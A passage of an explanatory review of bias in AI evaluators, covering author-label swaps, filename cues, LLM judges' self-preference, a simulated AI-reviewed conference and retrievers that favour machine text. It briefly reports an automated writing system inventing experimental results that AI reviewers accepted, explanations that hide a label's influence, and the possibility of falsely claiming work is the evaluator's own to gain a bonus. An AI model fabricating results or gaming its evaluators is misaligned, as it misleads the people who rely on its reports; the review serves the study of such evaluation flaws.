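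The claim best supported by measurement is that models make correlated errors, because they share training data and methods, and copies of one model share everything. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to share more of their errors, so making models more accurate may not solve the problem.

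Correlated errors matter when someone relies on many works at once. Suppose ten papers support the same conclusion, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption, it could be as high as 20%. Correlation is therefore a reason to count ten machine papers as less than ten separate pieces of evidence, but not to mark down any one of them, since each is still only 20% likely to be wrong. Adding more model reviewers may not help much either, since *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that a panel of nine model judges was equivalent to about two independent votes.

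### Work that is easy or hard to evaluate

How much the source matters also depends on the kind of work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate aims to improve a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text. Next is what he calls normal science, where researchers can test one another's claims with experiments and mathematics. The hardest is conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, where evaluators can do little except think and argue. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it isn't in the hardest category because people could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

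Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is like normal science, and he is fairly optimistic about evaluating it. He worries more about conceptual alignment research, where human experts persistently disagree about which work is correct.

An evaluator loses little accuracy by treating human and machine work equally when the work is easy to evaluate. If a thorough set of tests would expose any serious bug in a program, knowing who wrote it adds almost no information about its quality. Evaluators miss more errors in conceptual work, so authorship could in principle matter more there. But nobody has reliable figures for how often human or machine conceptual work is wrong. An evaluator that penalised machine-written philosophy would have to guess the size of the penalty, and perhaps even whether to penalise machines or people.

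Carlsmith also distinguishes judging an output from judging the process that produced it. A manager may catch an employee's accidental bugs but miss deliberately hidden ones, so the manager relies partly on evidence that the employee is honest. Reviewers often have such evidence about human colleagues, and Carlsmith thinks it may be harder to get for AI systems. He suggests testing a model on problems whose answers people can check, then studying how its behaviour carries over to harder ones. Such results are about a particular model, so they are much better evidence than knowing only that a machine wrote the work.

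### Same procedure, same error rates, extra checks

People who call for equal treatment may mean any of three policies. An evaluator can apply the same procedure to human and machine-written work, with the same instructions, evidence and cut-off. It can aim for the same error rates on both, a criterion known as equalised odds. Or it can check one kind of work more thoroughly to bring its error rates level with the other's.

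The same procedure guarantees the same error rates only under a particular condition. Let $E$ be the evidence the evaluator sees, with $Y$ for soundness and $S$ for the source as before. If the verdict depends only on $E$, the error rates will match whenever

$$P(E \mid Y, S) = P(E \mid Y).$$

Sound human work and sound machine work must look alike to the evaluator, and so must unsound human and machine work. Otherwise, treating human and machine work identically can be too lenient or too harsh on machine work.

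An equally stringent evaluator is too lenient when machine flaws are harder to see. In the journal example, the evaluator accepted 25% of works with hidden errors, whether human or machine-written, and such errors were more common in machine work.

Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, shows how identical treatment can be too harsh. She simulated a lender that scored people on their assets, debt and income and never saw their education. Among people who did pay their bills, those with less education were still less likely to get approval. The reason is that a score based on incomplete evidence tends to fall between a person's true ability and the average for their group. In Reich's model, the expected score for someone of true ability $a$ is

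$$(1-\gamma)\,\mu + \gamma a,$$

where $\mu$ is the group's average and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, measures how much of the variation in ability the evidence captures.

Suppose human manuscripts average 7 for quality, machine manuscripts average 5, and the cut-off for acceptance is 7. If $\gamma = 0.6$, a human manuscript of quality 8 has an expected score of $0.4 \times 7 + 0.6 \times 8 = 7.6$, while the expected score of a machine manuscript of the same quality is 6.8. The evaluator would typically accept the first and reject the second without knowing who wrote them. If better evidence about the machine manuscript raises $\gamma$ to 0.9, its expected score rises to 7.7.

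Extra checks are meant to provide better evidence. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) describes a classifier that gathers more facts about groups that are harder to judge. In a test that identified poor households in Mexico, this equalised both error rates across groups. An older method equalises them by randomising some decisions about the group the classifier judges better, which makes that group worse off without helping the other.

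Automated research systems may already produce extra evidence about their work, such as code and logs. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for flawed methods in papers by these systems. It was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, and 74% when it also had the code and logs. They recommend that journals require both for research that AI systems conduct autonomously. They tested only machine research, so their results don't show whether similar records would help as much with human papers.

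Extra checks on one source can equalize overall error rates while still treating identical flaws differently. Suppose the journal inspects the code behind machine works only, and this cuts the chance that it accepts a machine work with a hidden error from 25% to 14%. It now accepts about 14 of the 140 unsound machine works, or 10%, which matches the rate for unsound human works. But a human work with a hidden error still has a 25% chance of being accepted. If the journal inspected everyone's code with the same success, it would accept about 10% of unsound machine works and 7% of unsound human works. The overall rates would differ slightly, but the journal would check human and machine works equally for each kind of flaw and accept fewer unsound works. In either case, it would need to confirm that the inspections didn't lead it to reject more sound work.

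*Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019) considers the objection that gathering more data about one group burdens it unfairly, and replies that decision-makers can gather the data for everyone. Applying the same checks to every manuscript would also remove a reason to conceal a model's involvement, since admitting it would bring no additional checks. The drawback is more work, especially for people who don't keep the detailed logs that an automated system produces.

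Noriega-Campero and colleagues propose a less demanding alternative, in which the classifier keeps gathering evidence about each case until it is confident. In their tests, this tended to work better than giving each group a fixed amount of checking. A journal could use this method without knowing who wrote anything, but it would fail on flawed work that looks convincing, because the evaluator would become confident too early. Wen and colleagues found this pattern in human judges. After the model's training, the judges were more often confident that a wrong answer was correct than they had been before it.

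## Verdicts when the author is named

A label swap isolates the effect of an author's name because the text's soundness and its resemblance to chatbot writing stay the same. Researchers repeat each evaluation or average over many texts to account for random variation in verdicts. Many also add a blind condition with no author named, which shows whether one label raises scores or the other lowers them.

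### Literary style

*The human-authorship halo* tested people and models on the same material. In *Exercises in Style* (1947), Raymond Queneau retells one dull story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. The researchers took 30 of these from the English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. They asked 556 people and 13 models which version better matched the style. Some evaluators saw no author labels, some saw the correct labels, and some saw the labels reversed. In a second experiment, 14 models each wrote all 30 exercises and judged one another's versions against Queneau's, giving 17,596 verdicts.

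The table shows how often evaluators chose the machine-written version.

| Evaluators | No label | Labelled as AI | Labelled as human | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 |
| 13 models, GPT-4's versions | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 |
| 14 models, all 14 models' versions | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 |

Each of the 13 models shifted more than people did on average. The original labels were lopsided, since one named a celebrated author and the other GPT-4. But the researchers found shifts of similar size with plain "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" labels, and even when they credited the machine's version to "an award-winning AI".

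In the second experiment, reversing the labels changed which text the evaluator chose in 32.5% of cases. Random variation explains little of this, because the net shift of 25.8 points implies that about 29% of verdicts moved toward the text labelled human and only about 3% moved away from it.

The models also gave reasons, which three other language models sorted by criterion. A criterion reversed if an evaluator used it to favour one text under the true labels and the other text when the labels were swapped. This happened in 30% of the cases where an evaluator argued both times about whether a text followed the style's formal rules. The rate was similar for word choice and genre, but lower for novelty (13%) and clarity (9%). For every criterion, at least 85% of the reversals favoured the text labelled human. In the Cockney exercise, for example, evaluators praised the translation's phonetic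 spelling when it was correctly labelled as human work and called it "caricatured" when it was labelled as machine-written.

One exercise bans the letter "e", a rule that anyone can check. GPT-4's version breaks the rule nine times, and the human version never does. Models chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 trials when it was labeled AI-written and in 23 of 36 when it was labeled human-written. *The human-authorship halo* interprets this as leniency toward human rule-breaking. However, the 35-point shift is almost the same as the average across all 30 styles, so a general preference for the human label would explain it equally well. To show that models penalize a flaw more under a machine's name, the researchers would also have needed to test a version of GPT-4's text without the nine errors under both labels.

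### Opinions, facts and stories

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, found a much smaller difference between ratings under human and machine labels. They had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics, such as lockdowns and Taiwan's sovereignty. The same models then rated their agreement with each statement from 0 to 100%, giving 192,000 ratings in total. Each statement appeared under ten conditions: with no source, or attributed to a person, a person from each of three countries, an unnamed language model, or each of the four models by name.

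When no source was named, average agreement was above 90%. Attributing a statement to a language model lowered agreement by 0.85 points for Mistral, 0.53 for Deepseek Reasoner and 0.34 for Grok 2. Attributing it to "a person" also lowered agreement slightly, so the gap between the two labels was even smaller. But OpenAI's o3-mini agreed slightly more when given either source.

Nationality mattered far more. Deepseek Reasoner's agreement fell by 6 points overall when the author was "a person from China", and by 24 points on international politics. Its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the statement came from "a person" and 0% when it came from a person from China. Its stated reason was that a Chinese author should support the One-China principle. Germani and Spitale suspect that the models judge statements by the views they expect the author to hold.

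In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), six models chose between two texts, each followed by a sentence such as "Response 1 was written by a human author." The texts were 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and 100 pairs of stories. The researchers swapped the labels and measured how much more often each model chose the first text when it had the human label. On factual answers, the difference was 6 points for both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. On stories, it ranged from 7 points for Gemini to 45 for Gemma 3 27B.

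Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that evaluators rank sources in the order expert, human, LLM, unknown. The evidence for human over LLM is good, since all six models favoured the human label on stories. They report results for the expert label only for GPT-4o on factual answers, where "expert" gained 18 points over "unknown" and "human" gained 7. The evidence for LLM over unknown is weakest, because "LLM" beat "unknown" by 2 to 4 points in two models, which is 2 to 4 pairs out of 100 and could easily be chance. The "unknown" label also describes the text as "generated" by an unknown source, which may suggest a machine.

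### A different filename

A much subtler cue, the filename, can also change a score. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (November 2026), Popov asked three current models to mark the writing quality of four texts from 0 to 10. He had written all four himself and changed only the filename, for example from "Document.md" to "Document_from_Sergey.md" or "Document_from_ChatGPT.md". Each model marked each text 152 times under each of six filenames, for a total of 10,944 marks.

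Popov compared the chatbot names with the average of "Sergey" and the plain filename. The chatbot names lowered marks by 0.09 points with GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.20 with Gemini 4 Argon, but raised them by 0.12 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The increase with Sonnet comes from including the plain filename in the average. Popov's other results imply that Sonnet scored the plain filename about 0.25 points below "Sergey", and the chatbot names almost the same as "Sergey". Compared with "Sergey" alone, the chatbot names lowered marks by about 0.15 points with Sol and 0.25 with Argon.

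In a second experiment, the models gave 25,920 marks to 90 machine-written texts. Here all three models scored texts 0.11 to 0.13 points lower under chatbot names than under human names.

These averages are small, but the effects on individual texts are larger. Among Popov's own texts, naming Claude rather than a rival chatbot lowered Sonnet's mark for a book extract by 0.56 points and raised its mark for an exam answer by 0.75. In the second experiment, only 18% of the label-related variation in Sonnet's marks was consistent from text to text, compared with about 63% for the other two models. An auditor who tested Sonnet on a handful of texts could easily get the direction of the bias wrong.

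How the name reaches the model may also matter. Popov had to put the filename in the prompt because the service he used removed the names of uploaded files. With the exam answer, a Claude label in the prompt raised Sonnet's average mark from 3.56 to 4.25. When he uploaded the file through Claude's own software, the label lowered the mark from 4.77 to 4.49. This was a small check on one text, and the two setups also differed in other ways.

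### The evaluator's own name

An evaluator might also favour work that it believes is its own. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude evaluate one another's blog posts under true and false names. The name "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, no matter which model had written the post. False names shifted votes by up to 50 percentage points and quality ratings by up to 12. But a real model's name has a reputation, so a high score from Claude for a "Claude" post may not be due to self-preference.

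In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge sets of story requirements labelled "your own selection" or "another language model". Each set contained 20 ready-made requirements, such as a character or an event, that models had picked from a shared list of 200, which removed differences in prose. All ten judges scored a set higher when it was labelled as their own. The average gap was between 0.29 and 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, depending on which quality they were rating.

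The models gave this bonus whether or not the label was true. Sets labelled as the evaluator's own averaged 4.92 when the evaluator had chosen them and 4.91 when another model had. A submitter might therefore get the same bonus by falsely telling such an evaluator that the work was its own.

### Labels in the stated reasons

Marioriyad and colleagues found that the human or machine label appeared in only 0% to 2% of the six models' explanations for their verdicts. A low rate is unsurprising where the label changed few verdicts, but Gemma 3 27B's choice changed on at least 45 of the 100 story pairs when the labels were swapped. The label appeared in 1.5% of its explanations. It would have appeared in over 22% if at least one explanation for each of those pairs had acknowledged the label's influence.

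An explanation can mention the author even when the label did not affect the verdict. Qwen3-235B mentioned the authors' ethnicity in 46% of its explanations for factual answers, yet swapping the ethnicity labels moved its choices by only 3 points. An auditor who searches explanations for mentions of the author will miss most of the bias and may flag verdicts that the label did not affect.

In *The human-authorship halo*, the models' explanations covered dialect, rules and clarity, and any one of them could look reasonable. Reading them more closely would not reveal the contradiction, which appears only when an auditor swaps the labels on the same texts and compares the explanations. The models also generated these explanations after choosing, so they may be justifications rather than a record of how the models chose.

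### Inside the evaluator

Researchers can also look for a cue's effect in the model's internal calculations. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, July 2026) tested seven models with seven kinds of irrelevant cue, such as a claim that most reviewers disliked the answer. The source cue added the prefix "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" to an otherwise unchanged answer. With Llama 3.1 8B, "GPT-2:" lowered scores by an average of 0.38 points out of 10, while "GPT-4:" had almost no effect. Across all seven models, unfavourable cues generally lowered scores more than favourable ones raised them.

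As a model reads, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. In the three models whose hidden states they examined, Xu and colleagues compared these states with and without a cue and found that each kind of cue shifted them in a characteristic direction. They then tested whether the shift affects the score by changing the hidden state directly:

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

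where $h$ is the hidden state, $v$ is the direction associated with the cue and $\alpha$ sets the size and sign of the change. Adding the direction to an answer with no cue lowered its score, as the cue itself would have done. Subtracting it from an answer with the cue brought the score back close to normal. A random change of the same size had at most about a tenth of the effect.

This is good evidence that such a shift is enough to bias a score, although Xu and colleagues don't claim it is the only cause. They ran this test on three kinds of unfavourable cue, and their source cue compared two machines. Whether "human" and "machine" labels have a direction of their own remains untested.

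Hidden states may also help auditors. A simple classifier that used these directions predicted which scores would drop on three unseen sets of questions. It reached 0.82 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, compared with 0.63 for a language model that read only the text. But auditors need the evaluator's hidden states to do this, and companies that sell access to their models usually don't provide them.

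### Which way the bias runs

| Study | What evaluators did | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The human-authorship halo* | Chose the better stylistic match | Human or AI | Human label ahead, by shifts of 26 to 34 points |
| Marioriyad and colleagues | Chose the better story | Human or LLM | Human label ahead by 7 to 45 points |
| Germani and Spitale | Rated agreement from 0 to 100% | Person or LLM | Person ahead by less than 1 point |
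| Popov | Marked machine-written texts from 0 to 10 | Human or chatbot names | Human names ahead by 0.11 to 0.13 points |
| Chae and colleagues | Rated story requirements from 1 to 7 | Own work or another model's | Own work ahead by 0.29 to 0.57 points |

On average, evaluators favour texts labelled as human-written over those labelled as machine-written, though the bias varies across models and individual texts. Its size depends partly on how researchers measure it, because when an evaluator must choose between two closely matched texts, a small change in score can reverse the choice. Such a forced choice also combines two effects, because one text gains the human label as the other loses it. The task may matter too, since GPT-4o's preference for the human label was 6 points on factual answers and 16 on stories.

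Popov found small effects in the newest models, but this doesn't show that the bias is disappearing, because he also used scores and a weak cue, and nobody has repeated the literary-style experiment on the same models. None of these studies measured whether a label changes how often evaluators accept unsound work or reject sound work. They show that evaluators fail label invariance, but a journal would still need to know how many of its decisions are close enough to the cut-off for a label to change them.

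### Removing the label

The obvious remedy is to remove bylines, filenames and other metadata before the evaluator sees the work. Software can do this easily, and Popov suggests scrambling the metadata. A journal has to do this for every submission, because removing only the chatbots' names could leave named human authors with an advantage. All three of Popov's models scored his texts higher under "Sergey" than under the plain filename. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a press release about Germani and Spitale's study, suggests evaluating each text both with and without its source. This would reveal an effect of the label, but it would double the number of evaluations, and the journal would still have to decide which score to use.

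Removing the author label from a text leaves its wording intact, so its style can still hint at whether a person or a machine wrote it. Popov points out that deleting metadata leaves a text's cadence, any invisible watermark, and words that chatbots overuse, such as "load-bearing". Disguising the style would mean rewriting the text, which could change its argument or quality, and a model that did the rewriting could add a machine style to human work.

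## Verdicts when no author is named

An evaluator that never sees an author's name can still favour human or machine work, but a label swap can't reveal this bias. Testers have to compare a human text with a machine text instead. The two usually differ in quality as well as style, so an evaluator may prefer the machine text because it is better.

### A simulated conference

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, simulated a conference in which language models wrote half of the papers and reviewed all of them. The human half was 100 real ICLR submissions, ten from each of ten machine-learning topics. The researchers gave each paper's keywords to an automated writing system, which searched the literature, chose an idea, planned an experiment and wrote a paper in the conference's official template. DeepSeek-R1 generated the ideas and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the prose. Each human paper therefore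 had a machine counterpart on the same topic, but with a different idea and different results.

DeepSeek-R1 also simulated every role in the review. Three reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 10, authors replied, the reviewers revised their scores, and a chair added a rating. The system accepted any paper that averaged 6 or more. In a preliminary test on 100 human submissions, half of which the real conference had accepted, its decisions matched the conference's 73.7% of the time.

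Machine papers averaged 6.21 and human papers 5.94. The gap is only 0.28 points, but the acceptance cut-off lies between the two averages, so the system accepted 78% of the machine papers and 49% of the human ones. In pairs with the same keywords, the machine paper scored higher 66% of the time and the human paper 26%. Li and colleagues report the same pattern with GPT-4o, Qwen3 or Gemini 2.5 as the reviewer, so the gap is probably not due only to DeepSeek-R1 favouring DeepSeek's work.

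To check whether the machine papers really were better, the researchers asked people to compare 15 of the pairs. People preferred the human paper in 56.7% of cases and the machine paper in 33.3%. This is weak evidence. If two people judged each pair, those percentages mean 17 votes to 10 with 3 ties, and a split at least that uneven would happen about a quarter of the time if people had no preference. The researchers also chose the 15 pairs with the largest gaps in score, where the machine papers averaged 6.5 and the human papers 5.68. The evaluator is most likely to have overrated the machine paper in these pairs, so we can infer little from them about the other 85.

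The machine papers also had a flaw that would be hard to see in the text. The writing system predicted its results because running real experiments would have taken too long. Invented results can't support a paper's main claim, so none of the machine papers was sound, yet the evaluator accepted 78% of them. This very high false acceptance rate doesn't show unequal strictness, because the simulation included no human papers with invented results.

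Li and colleagues ran a better test of style by having a model polish the human papers paragraph by paragraph, changing the phrasing but not the content. Once the model had polished 40% of the text, the average score had risen from 5.69 to 5.94, a gain almost as large as the gap between human and machine papers. Some of that gain may be deserved, since reviewers can reasonably reward clearer writing, but the research had not changed.

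It is less clear which features of the prose raised the scores, though vocabulary may be one. Distinct words made up 43% of the text in machine papers and 26% in human papers, and Li and colleagues interpret this as greater variety in the machine papers. But the machine papers were also shorter, and short texts repeat fewer words than long ones, so length explains part of the difference.

A paper's topic may also affect its score. Human papers with more negative words in their abstracts, often those about bias, risk or attacks on AI systems, tended to score lower. Machine papers with more of these words scored higher, perhaps because their abstracts stayed upbeat whatever the subject. When the researchers had a model revise the rejected papers and resubmit them, every machine paper passed within two revisions, but 5% of the human papers still failed after five. Li and colleagues argue that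 the evaluator undervalued these papers. ICLR had accepted one of them in 2024, but its human reviewers gave the group scores of only about 5 out of 10.

### Evaluating the reviewers' comments

Reviews are written work too, and developers of automated reviewers need a way to grade them. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and the rest from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence.

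They judged 92.3% of the criticisms by each paper's best human reviewer to be correct, and 79.1% of those by its worst. The three models fell in between, at 82% to 86%. But the models' correct criticisms were more often significant. Of GPT-5.2's criticisms, 60.0% met all three criteria, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer.

Because this work is slow, Kim and colleagues also tested whether a model, which they call an AI meta-reviewer, could do the scientists' job. On 908 criticisms that two scientists had rated independently, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists about correctness 87.9% of the time, while the scientists agreed with each other 85.8% of the time.

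A meta-reviewer could agree with the scientists nearly this often without detecting any errors. The scientists considered most criticisms correct, so a meta-reviewer that approved everything would match them on 79% to 92% of criticisms, depending on who wrote them, but its false acceptance rate would be 100%. A single agreement figure also can't show whether a meta-reviewer is equally strict with human and AI criticisms.

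Kim and colleagues later built a benchmark in which an AI meta-reviewer grades AI reviewers. Comparing its results with the scientists' suggests that the meta-reviewer is lenient toward some of the AI reviewers.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that passed with the scientists | Criticisms that passed with the AI meta-reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 75.5% |
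| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 53.4% |

The comparison is rough, because the benchmark covers 78 papers rather than 82 and may include different criticisms. To establish source bias, testers would also need the meta-reviewer's pass rate for human criticisms. If the meta-reviewer passed many more of those than the scientists did, it would be lenient toward both human and machine criticisms.

Evaluators may treat human and AI criticisms unequally because the two look so different. A human reviewer of one chemistry paper asked in two sentences for a comparison with another simulation method, and the only reason given was that the method is commonly used. GPT-5.2 and the other models were instructed to support every claim with quotations. One AI criticism of the same paper quoted the manuscript, its source code and a software manual to argue that a calculation could fail. An evaluator that looks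 for explicit evidence will find more of it in the AI criticism, whether or not the point is right.

AI criticisms can also be wrong in ways that only a careful check would reveal. Claude Opus 4.5 criticized a paper on air pollution in China for not correcting for a known bias in climate models. The bias is real, but the scientist who rated the criticism pointed out that the paper describes its correction in lines 489 to 496. A meta-reviewer that knows the field but doesn't check the manuscript would probably miss this error.

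### Judges and their own answers

In the simulated conference, DeepSeek-R1 reviewed papers that were based on its own ideas, so self-preference could explain part of the gap. The usual test for self-preference gives a judge a question and two unlabelled answers, one of them its own, and counts how often it picks its own. Even without self-preference, the count can be high because the judge's answer is better, or because the question is so hard that the judge can't tell which is better and has to guess.

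Suppose a judge compares its answers with a rival's on 100 questions, and its own answer is better on 70 of them. It votes for itself on 63 of those 70 and on 15 of the other 30, so 63 of its 78 votes for itself are correct. Researchers therefore concentrate on the 30 questions where the judge's answer was worse. Its 15 votes for itself there may reflect bias, or the judge may have been guessing, since random choices would also favor its own answer about half the time.

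Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, a paper from January 2026, add a control for guessing. On each question where the judge's answer was worse, they find another model whose answer was also worse, and they substitute that answer for the judge's. The better answer stays the same. Let $s(x, a, b)$ be the probability that the judge votes for answer $a$ over answer $b$ on question $x$. Let $o_J$ be the judge's own inferior answer, $o_K$ the other model's inferior answer and $o_R$ the better answer. Self-preference is then the difference

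$$\Delta(x) = s(x, o_J, o_R) - s(x, o_K, o_R).$$

If the judge in the example votes for the other model's inferior answers on 14 of the 30 questions, its self-preference is one vote in 30, or about 3 percentage points rather than 50.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this control in 37,448 comparisons, using the methods of four earlier studies, including one that reworded answers to disguise their authors. On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference remained when the judge saw another model's inferior answer instead of its own, so only 10.4% could be a preference for its own work. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

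The average hides large differences between judges, as these examples show.

| Judge | Task | Votes for its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Multiple-choice knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | Following instructions | 43.5% | +22.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Multiple-choice knowledge | 35.5% | +0.3 points |
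| GPT-4 | News summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

GPT-4 and Gemma 2 look about equally biased before the correction. Afterwards, Gemma 2 still favours its own inferior answers, while GPT-4 judges its own inferior summaries more harshly than other models'. Some of the results are based on few cases. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, got only 20 of the mathematics problems wrong.

One objection is that a judge may repeat the mistake it made when answering a question, and so rate its own wrong answer above a different wrong answer from another model. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by restricting the comparison to models that had given the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar, though less precise.

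In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (April 2026), Yang, Hu and colleagues control for quality differently, by comparing only answers that seem equally good. They had 20 models answer the same 100 questions, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equal ones by other models. It saw every pair in both orders, and a vote for itself counted only if it chose its own answer both times.

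The measure of self-preference is

$$\beta = \rho - \rho_{\text{null}},$$

where $\rho$ is the share of pairs in which the judge chose its own answer both times. The baseline, $\rho_{\text{null}}$, comes from pairs of answers by two other models. The researchers designate one answer as the target and record how often the judge chooses it both times. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs and the target in 43.4%, so its self-preference is 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in only 19.3% of pairs and the target in 42.2%, which gives −0.229.

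Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no preference. A single self-preference figure for all language models would therefore be misleading. Seven of the 20 were also poor judges. Each picked the better answer less than 80% of the time even when the answers' scores differed by at least 2.5 points, and four did little better than chance.

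Subtracting the baseline doesn't quite remove a judge's general preferences for things such as style and length, although Yang and colleagues say it does. When either answer in a pair is equally likely to be the target, the baseline is half the share of pairs in which the judge makes a consistent choice, so it measures the judge's decisiveness rather than its preferences. A judge that prefers bullet points and writes in them will often choose its own answers, and the baseline won't correct for that.

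The results also depend on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judging which answers are equal in quality. Their scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, about twice the 0.25-point margin for treating two answers as equal. When three experts grouped a deliberately difficult sample of answers by quality, the automatic method agreed with them on 79.8% of pairs. If the two models overrate Claude's answers, Claude could look biased against itself because it judges them more accurately.

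Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by having judges compare the two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then choose the answer that won on most of them. In four models with high self-preference, this reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. LongCat's fell by 69.9%, so the average reduction for the other three was less than a fifth. Asking a judge to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict was less reliable and sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

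Neither study settles whether a judge recognises its own answers or just prefers their style. Either way, the judge is not equally strict with all answers, because it gives an inferior answer more credit when it is written in the style the judge prefers.

### How training creates a preference

Document retrieval offers the clearest evidence of where such a preference comes from. A retriever is a model that ranks passages by their relevance to a query. A dense retriever turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers called embeddings, and scores each passage by how closely its embedding matches the query's. Researchers can test retrievers on public collections in which a language model, usually Llama 2, has rewritten each human passage while keeping its meaning. The two versions should be about equally relevant to any query, so an unbiased retriever would show no overall preference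 for either source.

Many retrievers learn first from large amounts of text without relevance labels, then from queries paired with relevant passages. The second stage is known as relevance supervision, and its most common dataset is MS MARCO.

Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, compared four retrievers before and after training on MS MARCO. The test sets were SciFact, which contains scientific claims, and NQ320K, which contains general questions. The table shows each retriever's score for ranking the relevant human passage first minus its score for ranking the machine version first, as a percentage of the average of the two scores. Negative numbers mean a bias toward machine text.

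| Retriever | SciFact, before | SciFact, after | NQ320K, before | NQ320K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | −117.2 | −37.7 | +51.0 | −17.2 |
| Contriever | +19.9 | −25.5 | +17.7 | −22.6 |
| AugTriever TQGen+ | −11.3 | −75.9 | −95.6 | +7.4 |
| AugTriever All | +8.4 | −71.4 | −91.3 | −5.3 |

Before relevance supervision, the retrievers had no consistent preference between human and machine text. Afterwards, seven of the eight results favoured machine text. Xion and Nejdl conclude that training on MS MARCO consistently shifts rankings toward machine text, but three of the eight results shifted away from it because those retrievers started with an extreme preference for machine text. The training seems to bring retrievers with very different starting points to a more moderate preference for machine text.

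Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, found much the same on a larger scale. Five retrievers with relevance supervision favoured machine text on all 14 collections, though some differences could be due to chance. Other kinds of retriever gave mixed results. One of them, SimCSE, favoured human text on 13 of the 14 collections before training on MS MARCO and on none afterwards. The machine passages were often shorter than the originals, but lengthening them did not reverse the preference.

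Relevance supervision does not always have this effect. When Xion and Nejdl trained Contriever on the human passages in NQ320K instead of MS MARCO, it strongly favoured human text, with a score of +96.4. When they trained it on machine versions of the same passages, it favoured machine text, with a score of −49.7. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the training passages.

Huang and colleagues offer an explanation based on the loss that retrievers minimise in training. For a query $q$, a relevant passage $d^+$ and a set of other passages $d^-$, the standard loss is

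$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,d^+)}}{e^{s(q,d^+)} + \sum_{d^-} e^{s(q,d^-)}},$$

where $s$ is the retriever's score. The loss falls whenever the relevant passage's score rises relative to the others, for whatever reason. If the relevant passages in the training data also tend to be more fluent, the retriever can lower its loss by giving fluent passages higher scores in general. The score then contains one part that reflects meaning and another that reflects surface features:

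$$s(q,d) \approx s_{\text{meaning}}(q,d) + s_{\text{surface}}(q,d).$$

If machine text has the same surface features, it gains from the second part even when its meaning is identical to the human passage's.

With only one other passage, this loss has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss developers use to train reward models. A reward model could therefore come to score machine prose higher in the same way, if the texts annotators chose happened to share surface features with that prose. The retrieval experiments didn't test this.

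The feature that researchers have studied most is predictability. They measure it by perplexity, which for a passage of $n$ words is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that a language model gives to each word after reading the words before it. If every word had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10, and more predictable text has a lower value. Huang and colleagues found that relevant passages in MS MARCO have lower perplexity than the rest of the collection, and that machine passages have lower perplexity than the human originals.

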